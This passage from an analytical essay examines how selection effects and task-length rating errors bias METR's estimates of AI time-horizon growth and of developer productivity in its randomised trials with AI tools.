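If the success filter made every task look half as long as it is, correcting the error would double every model's horizon, because the curve depends only on t / h, the ratio of task length to horizon. The horizon's doubling time would stay the same.

Kwa and colleagues show why the growth rate matters more for forecasts than the starting horizon. They start with OpenAI o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assume it doubles every 218 days, so that it reaches a month of work (167 hours) in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by only 0.6 years, while doubling the time between doublings would delay it by another 4.8 years.

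But the success filter probably does not affect every task equally. People succeeded in 95% of attempts at the shortest tasks and in about half of attempts at the longer ones. Suppose the ratings are correct for tasks rated at one minute but half the correct length for tasks rated at eight hours, with the error growing steadily between them. METR's scale then has 8.9 doublings between the two lengths when it should have 9.9. Correcting this would shorten the measured doubling time from 207 days to 186, which is within the original 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

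This supports Kwa's argument in METR's January note that errors related to task length would not change the long-run trend much, because the tasks cover such a wide range. Nguyen and Fithian provide some further support. They estimated each model's ability from the tasks it passed and failed, with human times as additional information, and allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with task length. When rescaled to METR's units, these abilities almost matched METR's horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

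However, they also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 2 to 30 minutes with little improvement in the model, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires much more, so similar proportional increases in horizon can represent different amounts of progress.

Errors in the time ratings of long tasks have a larger effect on estimates of recent growth. If ratings are correct up to one hour but tasks rated at eight hours should be rated at sixteen, METR's scale has three doublings between those ratings where there should be four. A horizon that seems to double every four months over that range would actually double about every three.

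Errors in the estimates could have the opposite effect. Suppose two tasks both take 8 hours, but METR rates one at 4 hours from its successes and the other at 16 from an estimate. If a model that could do only the first task learns to do the second, it will seem to have gained two doublings in task length. abstractapplic warned that combining low times from successes with high estimates could make progress look too fast.

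When abstractapplic repeated METR's analysis in 2025 without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the trend hardly changed, possibly because most of those tasks were too hard for any model at the time, so their exact lengths made little difference. That explanation no longer holds for models with horizons of many hours. Kwa writes in a note that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, and credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, with pointing out that errors in their lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

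## Randomised trial: developers who would not work without AI

METR has also run two randomised trials to measure how much time AI saves software developers. A coin toss decides whether a developer may use AI on each task, so the tasks where AI is allowed are on average as hard as the tasks where it isn't. But the coin toss covers only the developers who agree to take part and the tasks they submit, and developers may leave some of those tasks unfinished.

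### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial. Sixteen developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and only then learned whether they could use it. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

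The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer on those where AI was allowed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Task selection affected this trial too. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less, and one developer described the tasks as ordinary work "sampled from the small end". Becker and colleagues could not tell which way this biased the result, because small, well-defined tasks may suit both AI and expert developers.

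The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the imbalance could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had not accidentally dropped any tasks, and saw no obvious bias in the tasks that developers dropped on purpose.

The slowdown is also uncertain because it comes from a single small trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* accounted for how much results usually differ between trials, partly by using collections of medical and economic trials. It estimated a 66–79% probability that the true average effect was a slowdown, depending on the assumptions.

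### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, when developers had better tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. The pay was now $50 an hour.

| Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
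| Second trial, new recruits (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR reports the last two results as speed-ups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means tasks took less time. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. The first two rows describe different groups, because six of the original developers are missing from the second.

METR said the new data did not reliably measure the effect of AI. It concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true benefit for these developers, because some developers had declined to take part and some participants had held back tasks.

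### Developers who declined

A growing share of developers told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR infers that the trial is missing the developers who expect the most from AI.

Suppose 60 of 100 developers agree to take part, and AI cuts their time by 5%. That figure is right for those 60, but the average for all 100 also depends on the 40 who declined. If AI would cut their time by 40%, the average saving is 19%, and the trial's figure is much too low. If they declined because they enjoy using AI, and it makes their work take 10% longer, the average is a 1% increase in time, and the trial overstates AI's benefit.

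Refusals therefore cannot make the estimate too low for METR's "these developers". They can make it too low for developers in general, but only if those who refuse would gain more from AI than those who accept. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could make a person reluctant to give it up even if it saved no time. One of them was torn about returning for the second trial, explaining, "I really like using AI!"

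METR thinks, based on interviews and surveys, that developers refused to work without AI mainly because they expected more of it, but that the pay cut probably contributed. The tools, pay and recruitment all changed between the trials, so the rise in refusals does not measure how much more useful AI had become.

The pay cut could even have biased the estimate upwards. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. If $50 an hour mainly deterred the most expert developers, those who remained may have gained more from AI than developers in general.

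### Tasks that developers kept back

Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose this developer has 80 tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and 20 of the kind they avoided, which take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If they submit only the 80, the trial will correctly show that AI saves no time on those tasks. Across all 100 tasks, though, AI cuts the total from 560 hours to 200, a saving of 64%.

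METR's inference is strongest for the time AI saves on all the work developers now do. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the trial underestimates that time. However, time saved is different from extra value produced, because people with AI take on jobs they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer produces four documents and eight code changes. Without AI, that work would have taken 12 hours, 50% more than the eight it took. But if the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, that value has risen by only 41%.

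If the engineer withholds two of the eight code changes from a trial, the remaining work takes 7 hours with AI and would take 10 without it, a gain of 43%. This overestimates the gain in value, even though the trial has missed some of the tasks that AI helps with most. If the engineer withholds four, the measured gain is 33%, which is too low. So even when withholding tasks guarantees a lower bound on time saved, it does not guarantee a lower bound on the gain in value.

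### Tasks left unfinished

Some developers in the second trial were less likely to complete a task if they could not use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. This is a more basic problem than refusal or withholding, which happen before the coin toss and leave a fair comparison among the remaining tasks. When developers give up after the coin toss, the tasks finished with and without AI may no longer be equally hard. Finishing is a collider, as responding at 12 months could be in the knee replacement study:

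AI allowed → finished the task ← task turned out to be easy

Suppose developers forecast that each of 40 tasks will take 3 hours without AI. In fact, half are easy and would take 1 hour without it, and half are hard and would take 5. AI cuts the time for each task by 20%. The coin toss puts 10 easy and 10 hard tasks in each group, and developers finish all 20 tasks in the AI group in an average of 2.4 hours each.

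| What happens without AI | Tasks finished | Average time | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers finish everything | 10 easy, 10 hard | 3.0 hours | 20% less time |
| They abandon half the hard tasks | 10 easy, 5 hard | 2.3 hours | 3% more time |
| They abandon half the easy tasks | 5 easy, 10 hard | 3.7 hours | 35% less time |

METR's lower bound holds if developers mostly abandon hard tasks, but not if they mostly abandon easy ones. Developers might abandon an easy task because a small fix no longer seems worth making by hand, but they seem more likely to give up on hard tasks. That would shorten the average time without AI, just as leaving out failed attempts shortens METR's human baselines. METR adjusts for the developers' forecasts, but the adjustment cannot help in this example because every forecast was the same.

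METR judged unequal completion to be less serious than refusal and withholding. An analyst could test that judgement by including every assigned task and treating the unfinished ones as censored at the point where the developer stopped. This would require a record of the hours spent on each unfinished task.

The recorded hours also have problems. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. If they counted the waiting time, work with AI would look slower than it was. Some also said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI.

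### How much the gains vary

METR's argument holds only if the benefits of AI vary between tasks and developers, and developers have some idea of where the benefits are largest. TFD (2026), an independent analyst, looked for both in the second trial's public data (*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*).

Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This difference is weak evidence that developers can partly predict where AI will help, which would support METR's inference about withheld tasks. TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly because larger thresholds seemed to produce larger differences. Tasks with larger forecast savings also tend to be longer, so length could explain some of the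 difference.

In a separate model that allowed the effect to differ between developers, the largest estimated saving for one person was 25%. TFD then assumed that half the data were missing and that the missing half resembled the tasks and developers with the largest gains, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect, and warns that the result is not a correction for selection. The result is also not an upper limit, because if developers withheld every task that AI makes ten times as fast, the remaining data would not show savings of that size.

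### Possible redesigns

METR has suggested giving all developers the same fixed task, which would stop them from withholding the tasks they least want to do without AI. Developers could still decline to take part or give up halfway. The researchers would also have to choose the task, and a task that suits everyone is unlikely to draw on years of experience with one project. Becker and colleagues think such experience helps to explain the slowdown they found. They cite an earlier experiment in which AI made developers 56% faster at a fixed task, building a basic web server.

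Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive trial could reduce all three problems, since people may tolerate a few days without AI for good pay. But short trials favour short tasks, and the cost rises as AI improves. At $150 an hour, the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without would cost $300 in the AI group and $3,000 in the other. METR could learn more from the extra money by randomly offering some developers $50 an hour and others $150. If the higher offer attracted people who gained more from AI, that would be direct evidence that low pay had biased the estimate downwards.

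METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none. A developer would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks. However, more people may refuse to take part, because someone who dislikes doing half their work without AI will dislike the chance of doing all of it that way even more. Those assigned to work without AI may also quit, which would bias the comparison just as unfinished tasks do. The estimate would also be less precise, because differences in speed between developers would no longer largely cancel out. With 57 developers, a few unusually fast people in one group could change the result.

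### Results since February 2026

METR's list of notes, which runs to mid-November 2026, and its list of research, which runs to 20 November, include no later trial of developers working with and without AI. METR has tried other methods, but these also have selection effects. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the first trial had shown that developers' own estimates can be far from their measured times.

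METR also studied AI's effect on research inside Anthropic and published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The closest successor to the developer trials is a pilot that uses the fixed-task design. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

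Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for refusing. Everyone also had the same task, so nobody could withhold the tasks best suited to AI. But the 1.8 figure is a comparison between two models. To estimate the gain over working without AI, METR would still need to compare people using at least one of the models with people using none.
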